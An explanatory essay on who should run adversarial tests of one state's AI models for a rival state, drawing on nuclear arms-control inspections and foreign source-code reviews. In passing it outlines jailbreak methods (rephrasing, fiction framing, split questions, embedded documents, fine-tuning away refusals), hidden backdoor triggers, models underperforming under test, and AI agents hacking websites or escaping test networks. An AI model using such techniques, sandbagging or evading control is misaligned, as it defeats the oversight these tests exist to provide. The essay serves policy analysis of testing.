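# Rival-state experts or neutral auditors: who should run adversarial tests of a state's AI models

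## What is tested, and why it matters who does the testing

Red-teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) model means attacking it to learn how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one group, the red team, plays the enemy. Companies that build large AI models red-team them before release, and several governments have set up institutes that do the same.

Adversarial testing becomes a diplomatic problem when one state claims its model is safe and another state does not believe it. Somebody then has to attack the model and report what fails. The doubting state could send its own experts, the two states could use auditors who answer to neither, or they could combine both approaches. As of early December 2026, no public agreement lets rival states test each other's models, so much of the evidence on these options comes from arms control, software inspection and research on auditors.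 That evidence applies only partly to AI.

### What a red-teamer does

A tester begins with a harm that somebody wants to rule out. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, proposes a short list for the two countries: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) adds the ability to deliberately evade a human operator's control. Something close to this has already happened. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal.

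Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The tester asks outright, and the model refuses. The tester then tries again in another language, as dialogue for a novel, as ten separate questions that each look like homework, or inside a document that the model has to summarise. Much of the skill in testing lies in adaptive attacks, which the tester revises in response to the model's earlier replies. Testers also automate the work by having a second AI model write thousands of variants and a program score the replies. The most promising variants go into the next round. To test an agent, the tester builds a mock computer network, gives the agent a task and some tools, and watches whether it stays within the limits of the task.

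Before an alarming reply counts as a finding, someone with the right expertise has to check that its instructions would work and that they go beyond what a textbook offers. Testers also have to record the version of the model, the exact steps, the safeguards in force and how often the attack succeeds, so that another team can repeat it. Two states would have to settle beforehand what counts as serious, and they may well disagree. An attack that works once in a thousand tries could look negligible to the model's owner but serious to a neighbour who is thinking about millions of users.

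When testing turns up no serious flaw, the report is a null result, and its worth depends heavily on who did the testing. Take the attack that works once in a thousand tries. If the tries are independent, a tester who makes 100 of them has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and a tester who makes 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. (Real tries are not independent. A good tester learns from each one, while a poor tester can repeat the same failing idea 3,000 times.)

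The same point holds for a whole test. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that a tester finds a serious flaw if there is one, and let *p* be the probability that a reader gives to such a flaw before the test. If the tester never reports a flaw that isn't there, then after a null result the reader should put the probability at

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If *p* starts at one half, a null result from a tester with a detection rate *d* of 0.9 lowers it to 9 percent. With a detection rate of 0.2, it falls only to 44 percent. The reader can't find *d* in the report and has to guess it from the testers' skill, time and access.

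### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its replies, as any customer can. This shows how the model behaves in ordinary use, with its safeguards in place. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests and add separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A tester faces both safeguards at once, and may spend the whole visit trying to get past the filters without learning much about the model itself.

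The owner can also let testers query the model with the safeguards off, by disabling the filters and, if willing, supplying a version that was never trained to refuse. Testers can then measure what the model is able to do. This matters because someone may find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and run it without the filters. Comparing these results with those from the safeguarded model also gives an idea of how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards alone.

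Testers can go further by fine-tuning the finished model, which means giving it additional training on examples they pick. A fairly small set of examples can be enough to undo its training to refuse. Adversaries may also naturally suspect that a model performs worse under test than it could, perhaps because its makers trained it to. Fine-tuning helps address this suspicion because training the model to do a task well can bring out an ability that questions alone did not reveal.

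The deepest access is to the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. With the weights, a tester can calculate how small changes to a request would shift the reply, and have a computer search for wording that makes the model fail. The tester can also examine the model's internal workings as it answers. If someone had altered a model so that a secret ten-digit code unlocked forbidden behaviour, a tester limited to queries would need about 116 days to try every code at a thousand queries a second, even knowing that the trigger was a ten-digit code. Access to the weights provides other ways to look for such a trigger, although no known method reliably finds every one. This access is also the most dangerous for the owner, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

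More access lets a capable team find more, but it doesn't replace skill. A weak team with the model's weights may well find less than a strong team that can only send queries.

### States A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, State A, the host state, hosts a new model and says that the model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Its rival, State B, doubts the claim and has reason to care, since an epidemic would spread beyond State A's border. State A also has a reason to allow outside testing. Sheehan argues that without information about the other side's testing, leaders will assume that the other side is neglecting safety in a reckless race.

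State B could send rival-state experts, meaning testers who work for State B or whom State B chooses. Alternatively, neutral auditors, who answer to neither State A nor State B, could run the tests. They could come from an international body or from State C, a third country with its own testing institute. The United States and China are the obvious pair, and either could be State A or State B. A real arrangement would probably be reciprocal, so each government would have to accept the same testing of its own models that it demanded for the other's.

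Some difficulties are the same whoever runs the tests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: confirming that testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the evaluation effective. State A could give testers a tamer model than the one it deploys, which could deceive State C's auditors as easily as State B's experts. Technical safeguards, such as a secure enclave (hardware that runs agreed code on data which neither side can read), are part of the remedy and work much the same whatever the testers' nationality. Security and effectiveness depend more on who the testers are. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is young, so testers may be unable to assess many important properties of a model even with the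 right model and a secure process.

The candidates can be compared on four standards. The first is detection, or how likely a tester is to find a serious flaw in State A's model with the time and access State A grants.

A report's credibility can differ with the reader and the result. A null result has to convince State B. A report of a serious flaw has to convince State A, or at least other governments, that State B did not invent or exaggerate it. Credibility can matter as much as skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State B thinks a very good tester, with a detection rate of 0.9, has only a 50 percent chance of disclosing a flaw it finds. For State B, the effective detection rate is then 0.45, and a null result lowers its estimated probability of a flaw from 50 percent to 35 percent. A null result from a mediocre tester with a detection rate of 0.5, whom State B trusts completely,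 lowers it to 33 percent, so the less skilled tester reassures State B slightly more.

Leakage is information that a test reveals unintentionally, and it can flow in both directions. Testers may learn details of the model or its safeguards, which is a sensitive issue given American accusations that Chinese firms copy US models. They may also learn which attacks work, and that knowledge is itself dangerous. State A can watch the attacks and learn what State B knows how to do and what it fears.

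The last standard is acceptability to the host. State A has to consent to the tests, and it can limit what it consents to. It might let State B's experts only query the model for a few days but let State C's auditors fine-tune it for a month. So a fair comparison often has to judge each team together with the access it would get, since a host may never offer both teams the same conditions.

### Where the US-China talks stand

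American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went poorly. Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and as MacCarthy and Schonander tell it the discussion veered into politics and trade. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The first round of the new dialogue took place in September, inside the two countries' trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month the two leaders agreed on a further round by November and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. ("Super intelligence"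 is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and Washington's lead in the dialogue, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

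Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention model testing. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared, just after the talks. The meeting's most concrete AI result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, which Bessent announced on television the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, none of the written statements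 released after the talks included that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round went ahead. A few days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

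Even if the talks deliver everything Bessent described, neither state would be testing the other's models. When states exchange methods, State A explains how it checks whether a model will help with pathogens, and State B uses that knowledge to test its own models better. State B still has not tested State A's model and has only State A's word for the results. A test by State B's experts or State C's auditors would produce evidence that does not come from State A.

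Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends exchange on these modest terms. He accepts that American officials cannot take their counterparts' word that they are testing for a risk. But he thinks that long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, and that this is worth knowing even without trust. He also sees a danger in such exchange, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is to share what adds much more to safety than to capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

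MacCarthy and Schonander also want an exchange of testing protocols and red-teaming methods, separate from any bargain. They write that Chinese access to the latest American models should not even be on the agenda, calling it "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from the analyst Paul Triolo. Events this year support their view. In April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and withheld the model from the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to a version with more safeguards, and by mid-July it had lifted the restrictions only on the version with more safeguards.

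Others, such as former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, want more ambitious agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander cite McGuire in order to disagree with him. Such constraints would need checking, and model tests are one way to do that. The prospects look poor for now. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

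The two countries do not face this obstacle equally, though. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, so users anywhere can download and modify them. American experts can therefore run adversarial tests on those models today, with access to the weights, without asking Beijing. They cannot do that with models that Chinese developers keep private, and testing a downloaded copy reveals little about the filters around the developer's own online service. Permission matters most for closed models, which include the most capable American ones, and the host can refuse it.

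## The case for the rival state's own experts

Suppose State A does give permission, and State B sends its own people. The case for them begins with who suffers if they miss something. If testers fail to notice that State A's model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, auditors from State C lose some reputation, but State B could get the epidemic. State B therefore has a strong reason to send good people and to keep them at work after a week of refusals. (Whether motivated testers really find more is a separate question, with evidence of its own.)

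State B would also choose what to test. Auditors who serve many governments tend to work from a shared list of dangers, which may leave out State B's particular fears. State B might worry about one make of controller in its own power stations, or about requests in a regional language that State A's developer barely covered when it trained the model to refuse. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that testing language models well in many languages takes varied linguistic and cultural expertise. Some of what State B knows is also secret. A government that has found a weak point in its own grid is very unlikely to tell an international body about it just to check whether a foreign model could find it too. Its own experts can already know about the weak point, although they would still have to stop State A from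 learning about it by watching the test.

State B's government can also more easily tell how far to trust a null result if its own experts ran the tests. With auditors, it has to judge whether they were competent, whether they reported everything, and whether State A pressured them. It can ask its own staff how long they spent on each attack and what they didn't have time to try. Because it hired the testers, its guess at their detection rate should be better than anyone else's.

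The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning late in the Cold War, when they let each other's officers and weapons scientists into missile bases and nuclear test sites.

### Inspectors with tape measures

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 missiles. National teams checked compliance, rather than an international inspectorate. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to set up an On-Site Inspection Agency to send out American inspectors and escort Soviet ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*.

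The two countries inspected each other often. They were entitled to a combined total of more than 340 inspections in the first full year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* says they carried out more than 230 in the first year. Early on, inspectors mostly checked declared stocks and watched the other side destroy missiles. American inspectors had seen the Soviets eliminate 1,846 missiles by May 1991, and the American agency escorted 270 foreign teams at US sites at home and in western Europe, according to the Federation.

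Each side could also make surprise visits to look for missiles that should have been removed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission* gives the quotas as 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A Soviet account reproduced by the Federation describes how a visit worked. Soviet inspectors landed at an agreed point of entry, where American escorts met them, and only then named the site they wanted to see. The Americans had nine hours to get them there. The inspectors spent up to 24 hours counting weapons and then made a report.

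The inspections were effective in large part because the inspectors chose the sites. The Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities and the United States 31, according to the US State Department's International Information Programs. If American inspectors had picked their 20 sites at random, any one Soviet facility would have had about a 15 percent chance of a visit in a given year, with hardly any time to hide anything. State B would want a model test to be similarly unpredictable, because if State A knows the questions in advance, it can train the model to refuse exactly those.

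Inspectors carried scales, measuring tapes, a rod and a camera, and compared what they found with the lists each side had supplied, according to a brochure from the On-Site Inspection Agency. That was usually enough, but the Soviet plant at Votkinsk needed more. It made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a permitted and slightly larger missile, so the Americans had to be sure that nobody was shipping an SS-20 inside an SS-25, as The Moscow Times recounts. The treaty let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other country for up to 13 years.

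Both sides also signed the results. The cover photograph of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* shows the American team chief and a Soviet colonel signing the inspection report in May 1991, when the Soviets eliminated the last of their 654 SS-20s. An officer from the inspected state who has signed the count will find it hard to claim later that it was invented.

The later START treaty on long-range weapons followed the same principle. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all had the right to inspect American sites, and Russians did most of the inspecting, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal. But inspection by rivals depends on tolerable relations. Under New START, the most recent treaty in the series, inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended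 its participation in 2023.

### Measuring each other's explosions

Counting missiles requires little technical judgement, but the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required much more. It grew out of a dispute in which neither side believed the other's science.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, in 1974. They did not ratify it for 16 years because they could not agree on how to check compliance. Participants recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) that around 160 accusations of cheating, from both sides, were on file in Geneva. American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Complete Historic Visit to U.S. Nuclear Site* reported at the time that the Soviets said the Americans had misread the seismic signals because they misunderstood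 Soviet geology. Some American scientists agreed with the Soviets.

Seismic readings from abroad did leave room for argument. The State Department put their uncertainty at a factor of two, as Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains. At a 95 percent confidence level, a 150-kiloton explosion could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons, and an explosion of 300 kilotons had one chance in 40 of appearing to comply. (A state that cheated twice had one chance in 1,600 of getting away with it both times, so the method was less hopeless than it sounds.)

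The Reagan administration wanted to replace these readings with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and track the shock wave as it moves along the cable. A bigger explosion produces a shock wave that starts out faster, so with a good model of the surrounding rock they can work out the yield. The Soviets and many American specialists thought seismology was good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*. Lamb, a physicist, was also sceptical of some claims for CORRTEX. He pointed out that, contrary to what witnesses had told Congress, its users could make systematic errors too.

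The two governments disagreed about whose method was better, so they agreed to explode one bomb in each country and have both sides measure both explosions. Preparations took most of a year. Delegations visited each other's test sites in January 1988. In June the two sides exchanged rock samples and data on five past explosions each, the first such figures the Soviet Union had provided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*. The teams compared their measurements of how shock waves travel through the rock before they compared any yields. John Shaner, a Los Alamos physicist, remembered some apprehension that the two sides' measurements and models might differ too much for them to agree on a final figure.

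Soviet scientists brought their own instruments to the Nevada explosion on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Don Eilers, another Los Alamos participant, said that the data matched well in both cases and gave yields with acceptable uncertainty. Outside seismologists could also check the yields. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, put the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) credits the experiments with making ratification possible, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

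The host was protected by limits on what equipment the visitors could bring and where they could put it. Under the protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), the testing state may examine the other side's equipment down to each component and has up to 45 days to reject anything it considers unsafe or too intrusive. For the main recording instruments, the visitors deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host picks one for use and may spend up to 30 days inspecting the other with no visitors in the room. Because the visitors don't know which set the host will open, they cannot safely hide a listening device in either. The set in use travels under both sides' seals, which prevents the host from quietly tampering with it. *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (Strategic Study India, 2014) reports a similar precaution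 in 1988, when the Soviets insisted on choosing between two identical American instrument trailers.

The protocol also requires all the visitors to be nationals of the verifying state. No more than 23 of them may survey the hole and take rock samples, and no more than five may watch the host load and seal the hole. The visitors must leave the host a copy of their survey data.

These limits mattered because a good enough instrument near a nuclear test can measure more than the yield. Lamb notes that governments usually ruled out radiochemical methods, which analyze the explosion's debris, partly because they can reveal the weapon's design. For the Nevada test, the Soviet team shipped two oscilloscopes that exceeded the agreed limit and could have recorded classified details of the American device's performance. Eilers thought Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical group, had sent them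 to show off. After the experiment, the two sides designed devices to stop the measuring cables from collecting classified information.

A year later, in July 1989, scientists tried something similar with a live warhead. An American team organised by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, joined Soviet scientists in measuring the radiation from a cruise missile warhead aboard a Soviet ship off Yalta (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990, *The Black Sea Experiment*). The Americans placed a sensitive detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead for 20 minutes. According to an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, their analysis revealed no militarily significant design details, not even the yield. The team was private, so this is weaker evidence about official testers, but it suggests that visitors with good instruments can learn what they came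 for and little else if the host controls where and for how long they measure.

Rival experts who work side by side for months may come to see each other less as rivals, which complicates the argument from motive. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that picked American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to them. That change probably helped the treaty, but it might be a drawback for a government that sends its own experts because it wants suspicious ones.

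### Reading a rival's source code

Software inspection is a closer comparison, because the inspector also has to look for a flaw whose form nobody knows in advance. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) revealed how many Western companies had agreed to let Russian authorities read the source code of security products, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, as a condition of selling them in Russia. The stated purpose was to check that foreign spy agencies had not hidden backdoors, or secret ways in, and Russia's requests had increased since 2014, according to the Reuters text in Egypt Independent's *Under pressure, Western tech firms bow to Russian demands*.

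SiliconANGLE's *US tech firms allowed Russia's government to view their source code* (2017) reports that two Russian agencies, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, had examined more than 28 products. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee were among the companies that allowed this. Russian technology firms did much of the reading for the authorities, and many of those firms had past or present links to Russian law enforcement or the military, according to the International Business Times. They worked in clean rooms, which are secure facilities where visitors can read code but not take it away.

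Symantec, an American maker of antivirus software, stopped cooperating with Russian source code reviews. It said that one of the laboratories, a Moscow firm called Echelon, "didn't meet our bar" for independence. The dispute illustrates the trouble with rival-state experts, because Echelon's closeness to the Russian authorities gave Moscow a reason to believe its reports and Symantec a reason to keep it out. When *Symantec Takes Stand Against Russian Source Code Review* (Brown, 2017) appeared that June, Symantec was the only Western technology company known to have refused publicly. *McAfee's Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (Reuters, 2017) reported that McAfee ended such reviews for all foreign governments in October, after some security experts had warned that states could use what they saw to mount cyberattacks.

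The Russian reviews are better evidence about consent than about detection, because little is publicly known about what the reviewers found. A British case is more useful evidence about detection.

### The Huawei centre

Britain wanted to use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in its phone networks, but worried about what might be inside. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. The British government vetted the staff, who needed a high level of security clearance. They could examine Huawei's source code as well as its finished products.

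Huawei therefore paid these testers and the British state gave them security clearance, an arrangement that British politicians disliked. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee argued that Huawei should not employ the people who checked it, and wanted staff from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to take over. The government left the staff with Huawei, largely because company employees had easier access to its code and engineers, but tightened supervision. From 2014 an Oversight Board reported every year on the centre's work. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, and its members came from government, the telecoms operators and Huawei. Outside accountants checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

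The Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the centre had told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues over the previous year. The Board also described serious and systematic defects in how Huawei wrote software. In one product, the centre's staff found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, so anyone fixing a flaw in the library would have had to find and fix it many times over.

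The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ responsible for network security, said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference and blamed poor engineering. British officials could easily have presented the defects as sabotage. This is only one case, and the Oversight Board included Huawei's own people, but it shows a suspicious government finding serious flaws without claiming the worst about them.

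The centre could not show that Huawei's equipment was safe. After eight years of access to the code, the Oversight Board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. This was partly because the staff often could not confirm that the code they had read in Banbury was the code running in British networks. Testers would face the same problem if State A gave them a less dangerous model than the one it deploys. In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply.

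### What the inspected side got

Reciprocity made the nuclear inspections acceptable. Each government put up with foreign officers at its bases because it wanted its own officers at the other side's bases. The two sides had equal rights but did not need to bear an equal burden, and one declared 133 facilities while the other declared 31. Reciprocity also made each side careful about the rules it asked for. According to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, the American linguists who translated for inspectors in the Soviet Union also escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States. People who do both jobs soon learn what it is like to face a demand for wider access. Politics also mattered, since Washington had long wanted on-site inspection and Moscow accepted it only under Gorbachev.

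The software companies agreed to the reviews to protect their sales. Russia bought an estimated $18.4 billion of information technology, the International Business Times reported, and a company that refused a review could lose its share. Symantec's chief executive, Greg Clark, said in Reuters' *Symantec CEO says source code reviews pose unacceptable risk* that his company sold little in Russia, so "We don't have to say yes." Huawei built a centre in Banbury to stay in the British market.

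Market access seems to give China little leverage to get American AI models tested there, because OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of mainland China and have no sales there to lose. China could perhaps use other trade, such as chips or minerals, as leverage, but model testing would then be one item in a much larger negotiation. Washington might have more leverage over Chinese models, since it could require outside testing before they enter the American market, although models that anyone can download would be difficult to keep out.

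Reciprocal testing would gain Washington nothing if Beijing offered only the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because American experts can already test those. In return for access to closed American models, Beijing would have to offer the models that Chinese companies keep closed or have not yet released, or the filters around their online services. American officials would probably not consider that a fair trade, at least while they believe their own models are ahead.

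It is also unclear whose consent a test would need. In the INF inspections, the government that signed the treaty also owned the missiles. The companies that admitted the Russian reviewers were private, and they could let a rival state's contractors read code even if Western security experts objected. An American AI developer might similarly refuse a test that the US government had promised, or want one that the government forbids.

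### A search with no end point

The most encouraging feature of nuclear inspections is that they had a clear end point, but this is also where the comparison with AI testing is weakest. INF inspectors had a list of missiles to check and a tape measure to check them with. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*, teams could extend a surprise inspection by up to eight hours if both sides agreed, and none did in the first three years. The Joint Verification Experiment required much better science, but it still produced a number in kilotons that the two sides could compare with an agreed limit. Adversarial testing of a model produces neither a full count nor a single number, so a team that has found nothing after a month can't know whether a second month would reveal something.

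This difference strengthens one part of the argument for rival-state experts. Any honest and competent tester can handle a task with a defined answer, but the result of an open-ended search depends on which attacks the testers think of and when they decide to stop. State B then has more reason to want its own people running the search.

The safeguards that made the nuclear visits tolerable would work less well for AI tests. The protocol works because visitors can list their instruments weeks beforehand, with descriptions and wiring diagrams, and then use only those instruments. An adaptive attack changes with each of the model's replies, so State B's experts could not list in advance what they would try. They could submit their software for inspection, just as the protocol lets the host open one of two identical sets of equipment. But the host learns little by taking apart a seismic recorder,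 whereas a copy of an attack program contains the attack, and State A could train the model against it before the test began.

Bucknall and colleagues, who mention the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for cooperation between rivals, are also cautious about direct testing. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and research into ways of verifying claims than on evaluations. In closer joint tests, the visitors may need privileged access to the model and the systems that run it, and could compromise both. They add that rivals should not necessarily avoid joint evaluations.

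The software cases are a better guide to what State B could expect. The Huawei centre had security-cleared staff, the source code and years to work, and it found hundreds of problems but could still give only limited assurance. With a month and query access, a team of State B's experts should probably hope to find serious flaws in State A's model rather than expect to certify that it has none.

### If the rival exaggerates

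State A can object that State B's experts have a reason to make the model look bad. An alarming report could embarrass State A, delay the release of a competing product or justify trade restrictions. The 160 accusations in Geneva show that states accuse each other on uncertain evidence, sometimes sincerely.

The best reply is that State A can ask for a replay. A tester can send a model the same requests again, whereas a seismologist could not explode the same bomb twice. State B's experts hand over their record of the attack, and State A's engineers run it while both sides watch. The replay needs only the wording that worked, even if the experts took 40,000 attempts to find it.

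Many attacks work only some of the time, so a single failed replay proves little. Suppose State B says that an attack succeeds once in 100 tries. If that is true, and the tries are independent, 500 replays have less than a 1 percent chance of producing no success. If the real rate is one in 1,000, that chance is about 61 percent. The two sides can therefore agree on a number of replays that would expose a large exaggeration, though a small one could easily go undetected.

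For this to work, State A must not be able to change the model between the test and the replay. The two sides could keep a sealed copy of the model file and record its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Tests of agents are harder to replay because the testers would also have to save the mock network. An agent that broke out of the network may have done so because of the network's exact state.

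A replay also cannot show how much a failure matters. In the nuclear case, the two governments had agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons before anyone took measurements. State A and State B would need a comparable limit for each danger they test, and even then specialists would have to argue over borderline cases.

Replay protects State A from invented flaws, but if State B's experts report that they found nothing, there is nothing to run again. Only State B's government can ask them privately what happened, so other governments have to consider that State B may have found a useful attack and kept it secret.

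## The case for neutral auditors

Neutral auditors have much less reason than State B's experts to keep a useful attack secret. Auditors from State C or an international body have no quarrel with State A in which they could use the attack. If they report to many governments, they would also have to deceive all of them to hide a finding.

State A's trade secrets are probably safer with them too. State B's own AI companies would like to know how State A's safeguards work. An international inspectorate builds no models and gains nothing from the knowledge, though someone could still bribe its staff or break into its computers. (State C is a less comfortable case if it has an AI industry of its own.)

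If State A risks less by admitting neutral auditors, it can give them more access, which may make up for their lack of skill. Suppose State B's experts would succeed at an attack once in 500 tries on average, and State C's less skilled auditors once in 1,000. If State A allows the experts 500 tries, they have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it allows the auditors 5,000, their chance is better than 99 percent. These figures are invented and again treat the tries as independent. They also rest on the political assumption that State A would allow the auditors more tries.

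Neutral auditors can also serve many countries at once. If ten countries with advanced models all sent experts to one another, a single round would take 90 visits, because each country would receive nine teams. A shared inspectorate could do it in ten. Most countries could not field a competent team themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its chemical weapons counterpart as models for AI. At the time, the IAEA had 178 member states and its counterpart had 193. Many of those members rely on international inspectors for most of what they know.

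State B may want support from countries that have no testers of their own. If it announces that State A's model helps people make pathogens, those countries can only choose which rival to believe. A neutral report gives them another source, and an international body gives them somewhere to act on it. In June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board considered a report from the agency's head and found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. An accusation from Washington alone would probably have persuaded fewer members.

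### How inspectors get in

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and watches countries destroy their chemical weapons. Both let the country being inspected vet the inspectors.

Under the IAEA's rules on inspectors, when the agency wants to send a new inspector to a country, its Director General writes to the government with the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it refuses, the agency has to propose someone else. The government can also withdraw its consent at any time. A set of slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describes this arrangement under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected." If repeated refusals impede inspections,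 however, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement allows the Director General to take them to the Board.

The OPCW's rules favour the inspectorate a little more. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends member states a list of its proposed inspectors, and a government that does not object in writing within 30 days has accepted them. It can object later without giving a reason, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified a government of an inspection, the government cannot remove anyone from that team.

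The OPCW has a type of inspection meant for disputes that closely resemble the one between States A and B. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse and which can begin at 12 hours' notice, according to Wasil and colleagues. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accuser and the accused from the inspection team. The drafters evidently thought that people from neither state should investigate a charge between rivals. There is little experience to learn from, since no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

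Both bodies also bind their staff to secrecy. The IAEA may share what it learns only with its Board and with employees who need it for their work, and only as far as necessary. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors study the design information on the government's premises and leave it there. OPCW staff may not pass information to any state, including their own. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires them to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and bars them from recording things they happen to see that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW and the host agree in advance which areas of each site inspectors may enter and how to store confidential papers there. The OPCW also has procedures for investigating leaks and a commission to settle disputes about them.

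Much of this could carry over to AI testing, because it concerns people more than chemicals or uranium. State A could keep its model on its own premises, as countries that host IAEA inspectors do with their designs. AI changes so fast that many secrets would lose their value before the five years of silence ended. The ban on incidental records would be harder to apply. An inspector at a chemical plant can usually tell what is irrelevant, but a red-teamer who gets an odd reply may not know for days whether it was the first sign of a flaw.

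### Where the precedents fall short

The inspectorates have an easier job than AI auditors would. OPCW inspectors may not operate the plant they are inspecting, so they ask the host's staff to run any process they want to see. A red-teamer has to operate the model thousands of times, so the host would have to let outsiders do far more than it lets inspectors do.

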